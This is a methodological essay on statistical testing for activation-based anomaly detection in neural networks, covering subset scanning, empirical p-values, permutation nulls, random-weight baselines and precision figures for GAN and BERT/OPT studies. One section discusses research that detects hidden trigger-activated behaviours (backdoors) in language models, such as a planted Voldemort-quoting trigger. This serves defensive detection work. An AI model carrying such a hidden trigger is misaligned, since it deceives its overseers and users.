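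Group scanning, which Cintas and colleagues introduced for generated images in 2021, can detect patterns that are too weak to see in a single input. If false sentences affect 20 of 768 independent units, and each affected unit has a 30% chance of a p-value at or below 0.05, a false sentence has about 43 p-values that small on average and a true one about 38. The standard deviation is about 6, so the total is nearly useless for telling them apart.

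Among the 20 affected units alone, however, a false sentence averages six small p-values and a true sentence averages one. Flagging sentences with at least four would catch 89% of the false ones and wrongly flag 1.6% of the true ones. The scan has a chance of finding those 20 units because they are the same for every false sentence. Across 80 false sentences, each affected unit has about 24 small p-values, compared with the four expected by chance.

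This advantage disappears if each abnormal input affects different units, or if too few inputs are abnormal for the shared units to stand out. After experiments with generated images, Cintas and colleagues recommended scanning images individually when 10% or less of the test set was generated.

They scanned networks trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, using 5,000 real images as the reference in most experiments. Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-Based Subset Scanning*, instead scanned the networks that generate the images. They compared ordinary outputs with outputs from a modified process that switches on usually inactive units, and asked people which images looked creative. Because the modification acts directly on the units, these outputs should be easier to detect by scanning activations than anomalies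 that come only from the input.

The AUC of a group scan compares whole test sets, whereas the AUC of an individual scan measures how well the scores separate abnormal inputs from normal ones. A higher AUC for the group scan therefore doesn't mean the group scan labels individual inputs more accurately.

### High activations, low activations or both

The p-values so far are small only for unusually high activations, in the right tail of the reference distribution. This makes sense for a unit whose activation is never negative and often zero, because a low activation is never surprising. But hidden states in language models can be positive or negative. When Rateike and colleagues applied subset scanning to BERT and OPT in 2023, they observed that anomalous sentences moved the activations in both directions.

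A left-tail p-value is calculated from the number of reference activations at or below the test activation. If a test activation is lower than 994 of 999 reference activations, its left-tail p-value is 0.006 and its right-tail p-value is 0.995, so a scan of the right tail would miss it. The usual two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the two, or 0.012. Rateike and colleagues write that earlier scans used the left tail, but the formulas in those papers give small p-values to high activations.

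They introduced two ways of combining the tails. One runs separate scans on the left-tail and right-tail p-values and flags every sentence that either scan returns. The other scans two-sided p-values repeatedly, removing the sentences in the highest-scoring subset from the test set after each scan, and flags all the sentences found in the first k scans. They used k = 3 in their main experiments.

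Separate scans for increases and decreases require each unit to move in a consistent direction, which excludes some noise. But if false sentences raise ten units and lower ten others, each scan can use only ten units, while a two-sided scan can use all 20. However, the two-sided scan doubles the p-value, so 0.04 becomes 0.08 and no longer passes a threshold of 0.05. It also treats a unit that is very high on one sentence and very low on another as if it had responded the same way to both.

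Both methods can accumulate false positives, because a true sentence ends up on the final list if any one scan returns it, and a scan returns its best subset even when no false sentences are left. The methods also combine only the sentences, while each scan has its own set of units, so no single set of units distinguishes the sentences on the final list. Another option would be to run a single scan with two columns for each unit, one per tail. This would keep the directions separate while still combining units that rise with units that fall. The linear-time property would still hold because every row would still have the same number of entries.

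*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a different way to detect unusual inputs without labelled examples of them. It groups safe inputs into clusters, selects a small set of dimensions within each cluster, and uses them to score new inputs. The method doesn't have to search for a new subset each time or require several abnormal inputs to share a pattern. However, dimensions chosen from safe inputs alone may not be the ones that an unfamiliar kind of anomaly changes, whereas a subset scan chooses its units from the test data.

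## Building the null distribution from forward passes

A trained network gives the same activations every time it processes the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. To build a null distribution, a researcher therefore has to vary something between runs, and what they vary determines the null hypothesis. In the table, B is the number of null values.

| What varies | Null hypothesis | Forward passes |
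|---|---|---|
| Reference inputs | At this unit, the test input's activation comes from the reference distribution | One per reference input |
| Clean test sets | The test set is an ordinary draw from the clean population | B × the size of the test set |
| Group labels | The activations have the same joint distribution in both groups | No new ones |
| Sets of units | The chosen set differs between the groups no more than a random set of the same size | No new ones |
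| Weights | The result is no stronger than in an untrained network of the same design | B × the number of inputs |
| Dropout or sampled tokens | For this one prompt, two conditions give the same distribution of activations | One pass or generation per repetition |

### From null values to a p-value

If b of the B null values are at least as extreme as the observed statistic, the empirical p-value is

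p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

When the null hypothesis is true, the observed statistic is one more draw from the null distribution. Without ties, it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values (the B null values and the observed one), so the probability that at most b null values are at least as large is (1 + b)/(1 + B).

Many researchers use b/B instead, but Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this produces too many false positives. With 20 null values, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens 9.5% of the time under the null (2 in 21). The error matters most when there are many tests. In a test of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have b/B equal to zero even if no gene differs between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a p-value of zero. Testing 30,000 sparse autoencoder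 features would give the same result.

The number of null values also limits how small a p-value can be. The last two columns give the largest b that still allows a rejection.

| B | Smallest p-value | One test at 0.05 | Bonferroni over 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0 | Cannot reject |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 4 | Cannot reject |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 49 | 0 |

For 32 layers, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, and reaching it requires at least 639 null values. With exactly 639, a single null value as large as the observed one prevents a rejection. With 6,399, the test can still reject if up to nine are as large.

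A solution that needs fewer null runs is to record the highest statistic across all layers in each run, and compare the observed maximum with these maxima. This is a single test, so 19 null values are enough to reach p = 0.05, and it accounts for the correlations between layers. The statistics need a common scale, or the layer with the largest activations will determine the maximum.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used this approach to test the largest difference in any feature's mean activation between two sets of prompts. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles of the labels. No shuffle reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

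### Reference inputs and how to store them

The number of reference inputs likewise limits how small the p-values in a subset scan can be. With 99 reference inputs, no activation can have a p-value below 0.01, however extreme it is.

Storing the reference activations becomes a problem for large models. A language model with 32 layers of 4,096 units produces 131,072 activations per token. At two bytes each, storing one row of activations for each of 10,000 reference inputs takes 2.6 GB. Storing every token of 100-token inputs would take 262 GB.

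*Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* replaces the raw activations with a histogram for each unit. In a network that generates art, with over 30,000 units, this reduced memory use from 834 to 570 MB and the time to compute p-values from 0.033 to 0.009 seconds. Building the histograms took 34 seconds. Fitting a smooth density curve to each unit instead used 1,400 MB, and computing the p-values took 44 seconds. The most common activation, such as zero, gets its own bin. All activations in the same bin get the same range of p-values, so wide bins lose information about extremes. If the highest bin holds 50 of 10,000 reference activations, the scan can't distinguish the most extreme activation from the fiftieth.

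Rateike and colleagues state that, if all the test sentences are normal, each unit's p-values will be uniformly distributed across sentences. This is true on average over possible reference sets, but not for any particular one. If the reference inputs happen to have low activations at some unit, normal test inputs will have too many small p-values there. With M test inputs and n reference inputs, the variance of the number of small p-values in a column is

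Mα(1 − α) × [1 + (M − 1)/(n + 2)].

For 800 normal test sentences, 999 reference sentences and a threshold of 0.05, we expect 40 small p-values per unit, with a standard deviation of 8.3. If the p-values were independent, the standard deviation would be 6.2. A scan selects units with high counts, so it will tend to pick those for which the reference set was unrepresentative.

### Why a scan scores highly on clean data

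A more serious problem is that the uniform distribution applies to a sub-table chosen in advance, whereas a scan chooses the sub-table with the most surprising p-values. With one normal input, a layer of 768 units and a fixed threshold of 0.05, about 38 units will have p-values below the threshold by chance, and the scan will select exactly those. All of the selected p-values are then below 0.05, instead of the expected 5%, so the Berk–Jones score is 38 × ln 20, or about 114, which would be overwhelming evidence of an anomaly if the set had been chosen in advance.

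Wang and colleagues studied this effect in graphs, where the scan considers only connected sets of nodes. They gave every node a random p-value, so the data contained no true anomaly. The expected score of the best set ranged from 131.7 in random graphs of 1,000 nodes to 2,677 in a real network of 21,363 nodes. A true anomaly must exceed these scores to be significant, which reduces the scan's power to detect weak signals. The maximisation also favours high thresholds and large sets, so the returned set tends to include many nodes whose p-values are small only by chance.

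They replace α in the Berk–Jones score with α′(N, α), the average share of small p-values in the highest-scoring connected set of N nodes when all p-values are random. They estimate α′ from 200 sets of random p-values. A set then scores highly only if its share of small p-values exceeds what the search would find by chance.

Hidden units usually have no graph to restrict the search. For a single input, the best set of ten units therefore almost always consists entirely of small p-values, so under this correction α′ is essentially 1 and no set of ten can stand out. At a fixed threshold, the highest Berk–Jones score is the total number of small p-values multiplied by ln(1/α). The calibrated scan of a single input therefore tests only whether the layer as a whole has more small p-values than usual. The choice of units adds information only when several inputs share the same set.

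Drawing random p-values independently, as Wang and colleagues did, would also be a mistake for a layer with correlated units. Under the null, 1,000 independent units produce 63 or more p-values below 0.05 less than 5% of the time. If the layer consists of 100 blocks of ten identical units, this happens about 23% of the time.

Another way to calibrate a scan is to shuffle the observed values among their positions and repeat the search. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues, 2015) points out that this makes sense only if the candidate sets have some structure, such as intervals of time. In an unrestricted scan of one input, shuffling the p-values among units leaves the highest score unchanged, so the scan's p-value is always 1.

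### Scanning clean test sets

The most direct way to calibrate a scan is to run it on data that contain no anomalies:

1. Draw B sets of clean inputs, each as large as the test set, from inputs outside the reference set.
2. Run them through the network and compute their p-values with the same reference set.
3. Scan each set in full, with the same thresholds and number of random restarts, and record the highest score.
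4. Compare the test set's highest score with these B scores.

The peculiarities of the shared reference set and the correlations between units affect the clean sets in the same way as the test set. The comparison is therefore fair even though the individual p-values aren't independent.

Building the null distribution takes a lot of data and time. With 100 null values and 800 sentences per set, the researcher needs 80,000 clean sentences. If each scan takes four minutes, 100 null values take almost seven hours and 1,000 take almost three days. However, the researcher can reuse the null distribution for later test sets of the same size, as long as the network, the layer and the reference set stay the same.

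Arias-Castro and colleagues describe a scan that needs even less calibration. It replaces the observations with their ranks, so the null distribution depends only on the amount of data and a single simulation is enough. With normal data, using ranks requires a signal only about 2.3% stronger for the same asymptotic power. But their result assumes independent observations, so it doesn't directly apply to correlated units.

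Drawing all the null sets from one small pool of clean inputs can make the null distribution too narrow, because the sets overlap. Sets of 800 from a pool of 1,600, for example, share half their members on average. When clean inputs are scarce, it is better to combine the reference and test inputs, choose a new test set at random from all of them, recompute the p-values and repeat the scan. This needs no new forward passes, but it can slightly reduce the power because any anomalous inputs will also appear in the shuffled test sets.

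### A null of 518 prompt groups

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used groups of prompts as their null distribution and did not search over units. They were looking for behaviours that a language model shows only in response to a trigger. In their main example, they trained a model to quote Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter.

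The method needs a second model that the researcher assumes is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues trained this model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should have similar activations on most prompts, but not on prompts that trigger behaviour missing from the training data. The score for a prompt is based on the cosine distance between the two models' activations at the last token.

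For the Harry Potter model, the average scores of 518 groups of ten prompts each were approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. A group of prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and a group of prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group contained the exact trigger.

A z-score of 6.06 would have a p-value below one in a billion if the distribution were normal, but we can't check that it is normal so far into the tail with only 518 groups. The empirical p-value of the top group is 1/518, or 0.0019. That would be good evidence for a group chosen in advance, but the top-ranked of 518 groups always has this p-value. A z-score of 2.74 is much weaker evidence, because we would expect one or two of 518 normal values to exceed it by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues also use a threshold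 of 1.645 for the top 5%, which about 26 groups will pass for any model.

The groups are not interchangeable. Two models with different safety training will often handle sensitive requests differently, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, so groups of such requests can have high scores without any hidden behaviour. They used the same 518 groups for all 12 suspect models, so a better test is to compare a group's score on one suspect with its scores on suspects with unrelated triggers. However, this gives at most 11 controls, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083.

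They also tested whether groups related to the trigger ranked near the top, using 20,000 random rankings as the null. The ranking score, which is 1 for a perfect order, was 0.776 for the Harry Potter model, compared with a random average of 0.181 and a standard deviation of 0.049. For political censorship in a DeepSeek model, the score was 0.217, only 1.2 standard deviations above the random average of 0.158.

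### Shuffling the labels

When every input has a group label, the researcher can run each input through the network once, store the activations, and recompute the statistic after each shuffle of the labels. This needs no new forward passes, so computing thousands of null values is practical for a simple statistic.

Very small groups limit the number of distinct shuffles. There are 70 ways to divide eight inputs into two labeled groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If swapping the two group labels doesn't change the statistic, the minimum is 1/35, or 0.029. Drawing 10,000 random shuffles doesn't help, because they only repeat the same 70 divisions.

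Each shuffle has to repeat every step that used the labels. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction in activation space that orders 75 social roles on five levels, from micro to macro. The direction comes from the difference between the roles at the two lowest levels and those at the two highest. When the researchers kept this direction fixed and shuffled only the labels, they found strong evidence that it orders the roles. The evidence was weaker when they rebuilt the direction in each of 20,000 shuffles. A direction built from random labels also separates the roles used to build it, and only the rebuilt null includes this effect.

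Choosing a layer, selecting units and tuning a probe's regularisation also use the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) refits its classifier for each of 1,000 shuffles. In the test where the original analysis tuned the regularisation strength, it also tunes it again for each shuffle.

### When shuffling is not valid

A permutation test requires the inputs to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that rearranging them, or equivalently their labels, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) explain that some shuffles of dependent data create data sets that lack the original dependence and so don't belong in the null distribution.

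Tokens from the same prompt are a common example of dependent observations. Suppose each group has 50 prompts, and we record a unit's activation at 20 tokens per prompt. If activations within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of each group's average is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be for independent tokens. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the prompts, so the null distribution is too narrow by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6. A test at the 0.05 level will reject the null about 45% of the time when the groups don't differ.

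Shuffling whole prompts avoids this. Winkler and colleagues require the blocks to have the same size and internal dependence. Prompts of different lengths don't meet this condition exactly, but taking the same number of tokens from each prompt helps.

Paraphrases of one template cause the same problem. If every template has a true and a false version, the researcher should swap labels only within each template. If each template appears in only one group, all of its paraphrases have to change groups together. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls these two cases within-block and whole-block exchangeability.

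Both remedies reduce the number of possible shuffles. Ten templates with one true and one false version each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. Six templates, three true and three false, allow only 20 arrangements when all paraphrases of a template have to be shuffled together. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.05, even with hundreds of paraphrases per template.

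The data in *Same Evidence, Different Target* have a similar structure. The examples are grouped into scenarios, and each example has one of four labels. For each scenario, a shuffle draws a random one-to-one reassignment of the four labels and applies it to all the scenario's examples, so examples that shared a label before the shuffle still share one afterwards.

An unrestricted permutation test may also reject because the groups differ in length or topic. If the false sentences are longer, for example, the test may reject because the activations depend on length. The distributions do differ, but this is not evidence that the activations distinguish true from false sentences. Shuffling labels only among sentences of similar length preserves the length difference between the shuffled groups. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles category labels among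 words of similar length for this reason.

This works only if the two groups overlap in sentence length. If every false sentence is longer than every true one, no labels can be swapped and the p-value is 1. Length can also confound a scan without labels, because a test set with longer sentences than the reference set may look anomalous. The researcher should match the clean test sets to the suspect one in length, topic and format.

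Shuffling only within groups of related models can make a significant result nonsignificant. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined whether measurements of 21 language models' internal representations predict how well the models transfer between languages. One measurement had a rank correlation of 0.839 with transfer. Its p-value was 0.0001 when the researchers shuffled scores freely among all the models, but 0.405 when they shuffled only within model families. For another measurement, with a correlation of 0.901, the p-value rose from 0.0001 to 0.014. Models from the same family tend to resemble each other, so 21 models provide less evidence than 21 independent observations. But shuffling within small families also has low power, so the p-value of 0.405 doesn't show that the first measurement is useless.

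### Comparing with random sets of units

With enough inputs, almost any large set of units will activate differently on true and false sentences. To test whether a particular set differs more than others, a researcher can use the stored activations to compute the same statistic for many random sets of equal size from the same layer.

Geneticists use both kinds of test for sets of genes. *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data* distinguishes two null hypotheses. Under the self-contained null, the genes in the set are not associated with a trait. Under the competitive null, they are associated with it as much as the genes outside the set are. Label shuffling usually tests the self-contained null. According to *Integrative set enrichment testing for multiple omics platforms*, a common objection to this null is that a single gene can be enough to reject it.

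The competitive null has a more serious statistical problem. *Gene Set Analysis* reports the criticism that comparing a set with random genes ignores correlations within the set, and can flag a set only because its genes are correlated. The same can happen with hidden units. Suppose the groups don't differ, and the chosen set has five blocks of ten identical units while the rest of the layer's units are independent. The sum of squared z-scores averages 50 both for the chosen set and for random sets of 50 units, but it varies much more for the chosen set. The chosen set's sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the random sets about 24% of the time.

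Goeman and Bühlmann concluded that gene sampling can lead to serious errors because it relies on the untenable assumption that genes are independent. *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* therefore concentrated on methods that resample the subjects instead. Units chosen because they respond to the same concept will usually be correlated, so this objection also applies to them.

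If half of a layer's units are zero for every input, random sets drawn from the whole layer will contain many of them, and any set of active units will look special. Drawing the random sets from units with variances similar to those of the tested units avoids this. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a similar control when it removes part of a model's activations, by separately removing a random subspace that accounts for the same share of the variance.

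Researchers can also compare one direction in activation space with random directions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses random directions that match the covariance of the activations, and also refits its own direction after shuffling the labels. The random directions test whether a typical direction would have the same effect on the model's output. The refitted directions test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce that effect, which proved to be the stricter test.

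The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares selected windows of a network with 30 or 50 random windows of the same width, which gives minimum p-values of 0.032 and 0.020. In Llama-3.2-3B, the selected windows outperformed the null in all 17 comparisons, but only five of the p-values were below 0.05. With a Bonferroni correction for 17 comparisons, reaching significance at the 0.05 level would require at least 339 random windows.

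### Random weights and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result with a BERT network given random weights. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and each sentence's activations were averaged over its tokens. Some principal components of the activations correlated with the sentiment of the reviews at an uncorrected p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment with some success.

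The correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests, as the paper notes. The probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives different activations for different words, and words such as "terrible" predict sentiment. A test that compares positive and negative reviews can therefore correctly reject the null in an untrained network by detecting a difference that was already in the inputs.

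To find out what training adds, a researcher can run the same inputs through many networks with random weights and recompute the statistic for each. In a test on BERT, researchers trained probes on 1,000 review sentences with ten-fold cross-validation and compared the trained network with 100 random ones. Probes on every layer of the trained network scored well above chance, and their advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. But no layer's advantage was significant at the 0.05 level, which means that for each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks gave a probe at least as accurate.

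They also trained probes to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences, and only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since the individual words already provide much of it. With 100 random networks, no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would require at least 239 random networks.

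A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. By its final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training had added spatial information beyond that in the embeddings.

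The paper claims that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the null randomises all the weights. This is too strong, because at the 0.05 level up to 5% of random networks will still pass the test. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) more carefully calls its random-weight models a matched reference instead of a permutation null, and uses them to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

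Random networks need no training, but running 1,000 sentences through 100 of them takes 100,000 forward passes. Some studies use only one random network per model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models and in one random version of each. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.801 with its trained weights and 0.608 with random ones. The gap is informative, but with a single null value the smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

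*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests nulls that take less compute, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations. Hotelling's test, the energy distance and MMD with a Gaussian kernel give the same result after any rotation, so their p-value would always be 1. Rotation is more useful for tests of single units and for subset scans, where it tests whether the difference is concentrated in individual units more than in random directions.

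### Repeating a single input

Repeated passes with one prompt give different activations if the process includes a random step. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during each pass. Sampled generation draws each new token from the model's probabilities, so the activations differ once the generated texts diverge.

This variation can't serve as the null for a comparison between groups of inputs. Suppose we generate 50 continuations of one true sentence and 50 of another. A good test will usually find that their activations differ because the sentences are different. Comparing a true sentence with a false one in this way would also give a tiny p-value, but that wouldn't be evidence about truth in general. Generating 50 continuations for each of 20 prompts gives 1,000 rows but only 20 independent prompts.

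Sampled generation suits research questions about a single prompt. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to list as many animals as they could, with 100 random seeds for each model and layer. They compared activations when a model stayed within a category, such as sea animals, with activations when it switched to another. They trained and tested their probes on different categories, which made it harder for the probes to succeed by recognising particular kinds of animal. In Gemma-2-9B, the best AUC for telling switches from continuations was 0.87 at the switch and 0.72 just before it. These results describe the models' behaviour on that prompt, and other prompts would need their own test.

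Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), in *MMD-Flagger*, use the variation among answers to the same prompt to detect false statements. They generate five answers at each of ten sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is, and use MMD to measure how far these answers are from the original one. An unusual pattern across the temperatures suggests that the original answer is unreliable. With hidden states, the AUC for detecting false answers in three small Llama and Gemma models ranged from 0.36 to 0.57, little better than guessing at best. Combining several kinds of features gave an AUC of 0.75 for the Gemma model, 0.62 for the larger Llama model, and 0.52 for the smaller Llama model, the last of which is lower than the best result with hidden states alone. The method needs 50 extra generations per prompt, each with one forward pass per token.

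## Measured detection power and precision

If the scores of clean and anomalous test sets follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detection power (AUC) of 0.95 corresponds to a power of about 75% at the 0.05 level and 50% at the 0.01 level, not 95%. The conversion depends on the shape of the distributions. At an AUC of 0.90, power at the 0.05 level is about 57% for normal scores, but 81% if four in five anomalous sets score above every clean set and the rest are indistinguishable from clean sets.

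Neither number shows how well a scan labels the inputs within a set, which is what precision and recall measure.

### Group scans of generated images

In 2021, Cintas and colleagues tested a group scan called SubsetGAN on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them apart from real ones. The researchers scanned the discriminator's layers, using 5,000 real images as the reference set in most experiments. They drew the test sets from another 1,000 real images and 1,500 generated ones, and varied the share of generated images from 10% to 50%.

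One of the GANs, StarGAN, edits photographs of faces, for example by changing the hair colour. The table gives the AUC for each convolutional layer of its discriminator.

| Layer | Group scan, 50% edited | Group scan, 20% edited | Individual scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.225 |
| Convolution 2 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.351 |
| Convolution 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Convolution 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
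| Convolution 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Convolution 6 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.258 |

The group scan has the higher AUC in every layer, but the difference is small in layers 3 to 5, where scanning one image at a time already works well.

Grouping images can raise the AUC even if their scores are simply averaged. Suppose individual scores have an AUC of 0.65 and follow normal distributions. Averaging the scores in sets of 100 images gives an AUC of about 0.97 for distinguishing sets with 50% generated images from clean sets. With 10% generated images, the AUC is only 0.65, the same as for single images. Averaging n scores multiplies the difference in mean score, measured in standard deviations, by the generated share times √n, so averaging 100 images helps only when the share is above 10%. A fair test of group scanning would compare it with such averages, because the individual AUCs in the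 table are for single images.

Cintas and colleagues recommended individual scans when 10% or less of the images are generated, but in some of their results individual scans were already better at 30%. For the second convolution of a discriminator for handwritten digits, individual scans with the Berk–Jones score had an AUC of 0.956. Group scans had an AUC of 1.0 when 50% of the images were generated, but 0.781 at 30%. With Higher Criticism, group scans were still better at 30%, with an AUC of 0.758 compared with 0.661 for individual scans.

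By contrast, group scans did better than individual scans in the 2022 study of creative images by Cintas and colleagues. With 10% creative images, group scans of the generator's activations had AUCs of 0.949 to 0.972 on three collections, while individual scans had AUCs of 0.531 to 0.626. Averaging can't explain this gain, because the test sets came from a pool of only 100 normal and 100 creative samples. More likely, the modification switches on particular units, so the creative images share a strong pattern. Because the pool was small, the clean sets also overlapped heavily, which may have made their scores too similar and inflated the AUC. In any case, the method has no fixed share at which individual scans become better.

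SubsetGAN's comparison with two earlier detectors, FakeSpotter and AutoGAN, shows how much the choice of measure matters. On faces generated by another GAN, PGGAN, the results were:

| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubsetGAN, group scan | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.900 |
| FakeSpotter | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| AutoGAN | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.974 |

The 2021 paper concludes that SubsetGAN consistently outperformed two other detectors, FakeSpotter and AutoGAN. SubsetGAN had the highest AUC, but that figure is for whole test sets, and FakeSpotter labelled individual faces with higher precision and recall. SubsetGAN's individual scan, which allows a more direct comparison, had an AUC of 0.950. SubsetGAN's advantage is much clearer on StarGAN's edited photographs, where the individual scan had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.881 for FakeSpotter and 0.656 for AutoGAN.

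These scans also used each GAN's own discriminator, which a researcher may not have for images of unknown origin. When the researchers instead used two general classifiers they had trained on both kinds of generated image, the group scan had AUCs of 0.941 and 0.994.

### AUCs far below 0.5

In the last layers of the digit discriminator, the group AUC was 0.059 with 50% generated images and 0.185 with 30%. An AUC of 0.059 means a clean set scored higher than a contaminated set about 94% of the time. Random noise would give values near 0.5 and would not lower the AUC as the share of generated images rose.

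A likely explanation is that the p-values are one-sided, so they are small only for unusually high activations. The final layer of this kind of discriminator normally has a single output, which is high for images it classifies as real. Generated digits should therefore have low activations and large p-values there. Replacing real images with generated ones then removes some of the small p-values that a clean set has by chance, which lowers the highest score.

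The PGGAN results fit this explanation. In that discriminator's decision layer, when half the images were generated, the scan had a precision of 0.326 and a recall of 0.218. These figures imply that it flagged about 45% of the real images but only 22% of the generated ones. A scan for unusually low activations would test the explanation directly, but the study scanned only for unusually high ones (the right tail). Reversing the scores would not be fair, because a researcher without labels wouldn't know which layers to reverse.

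In StarGAN's first layer, edited photographs had lower individual scores than real ones (AUC 0.225), yet the group scan perfectly detected sets with 50% edited images. This could happen if edited images have fewer unusually high activations overall but have them in the same units across images, because a group scan can detect that overlap while an individual scan depends mainly on the total number of high activations.

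### Why precision falls when anomalies are rare

The clearest data on precision come from one layer of the PGGAN discriminator, where Cintas and colleagues ran 200 scans for each share of generated images. We can work out the false positive rate, the share of real images that the scan flagged, from the reported figures. If π is the generated share, P the precision and R the recall, it is

F = R × [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − P)/P].

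The last column of the table gives the precision we would expect if F had stayed at its value for 50% generated images.

| Generated share | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.900 | 5.6% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.909 | 0.900 | 6.0% | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.859 | 0.904 | 6.4% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.759 | 0.912 | 7.2% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.483 | 0.938 | 11.2% | 0.65 |

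Precision fell from 0.94 to 0.48. A set with fewer generated images has more real ones to flag by mistake, and this alone would have lowered precision to 0.65, which is nearly two-thirds of the fall. The rest occurred because the false positive rate doubled.

The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over the 200 runs. Precision varied a lot at the 10% share (standard deviation 0.162), so the true average false positive rate was probably somewhat higher than 11%.

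A group scan's expected recall and false positive rate can change with the share of generated images because it selects its units from the test set, unlike a classifier that labels one image at a time with a fixed threshold. With fewer generated images, the affected units stand out less, and the scan probably selects more units that are highly active by chance in some real images. At the 10% share, it flagged about 19% of all images, nearly twice as many as were generated. Flagging this many images also explains why recall rose slightly as the task became harder.

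### True and false sentences in BERT and OPT

In 2023, Rateike and colleagues compared their scans of BERT and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT with a supervised classifier that predicts from the activations whether a sentence is true. The reference set contained 1,500 true sentences about cities. The researchers drew ten test sets from a larger pool, each with 800 sentences, 80 of them false.

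The table shows the scan that combines the left and right tails. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over the ten test sets.

| Model and layer | Scan precision | Scan recall | Classifier precision | Classifier recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 10 | 0.091 (0.017) | 0.610 (0.062) | 0.099 (0.006) | 0.730 (0.046) |
| BERT, 12 | 0.065 (0.029) | 0.465 (0.246) | 0.128 (0.017) | 0.428 (0.059) |
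| OPT, 20 | 0.450 (0.034) | 0.605 (0.055) | 0.330 (0.018) | 0.742 (0.041) |
| OPT, 24 | 0.693 (0.272) | 0.418 (0.146) | 0.274 (0.015) | 0.752 (0.034) |

Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 0.10, so neither method was much use on BERT. Rateike and colleagues take this as confirmation that BERT has a limited capacity to represent false statements. The evidence is weak, because both methods could miss information in the activations.

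On layer 24 of OPT, the scan flagged an average of 61 sentences, of which about 33 were false statements. The classifier flagged 220, of which about 60 were false statements. The scan's false positive rate was about 4%, compared with 22% for the classifier. Dividing 33 by 61 gives a precision of 0.55, lower than the reported 0.693. The reported figure is higher because it averages the precision of the ten test sets, so a set with a few correct flags counts as much as a set with many wrong ones.

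This result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.272. The appendix gives very different figures for what appears to be the same scan of layer 24, with a precision of 0.191 and a recall of 0.462. If those figures are typical, the scan did worse than the classifier on both measures. The layer 20 result is less striking but more reliable, because the scan's precision was 0.450 and the classifier's was 0.330, a difference several times larger than the standard deviations.

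The scan also had an advantage because its reference set contained true sentences about cities, the topic of the test, although it needed no false sentences. The classifier learned from 1,739 false and 1,688 true sentences about inventions, chemical elements, animals and scientific facts, so it had to generalise to a new topic. Rateike and colleagues also describe a classifier trained on 989 true and 989 false sentences about cities, but they leave it out of their main comparison. Including it would show how much of the difference was due to the topic.

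The classifier was trained on a nearly balanced set but tested on sets in which only 10% of the sentences were false, so we expect it to flag too many. A stricter threshold would probably have raised its precision and lowered its recall. Because we have only one precision and one recall for each method, we can't tell which would do better if both flagged 61 sentences.

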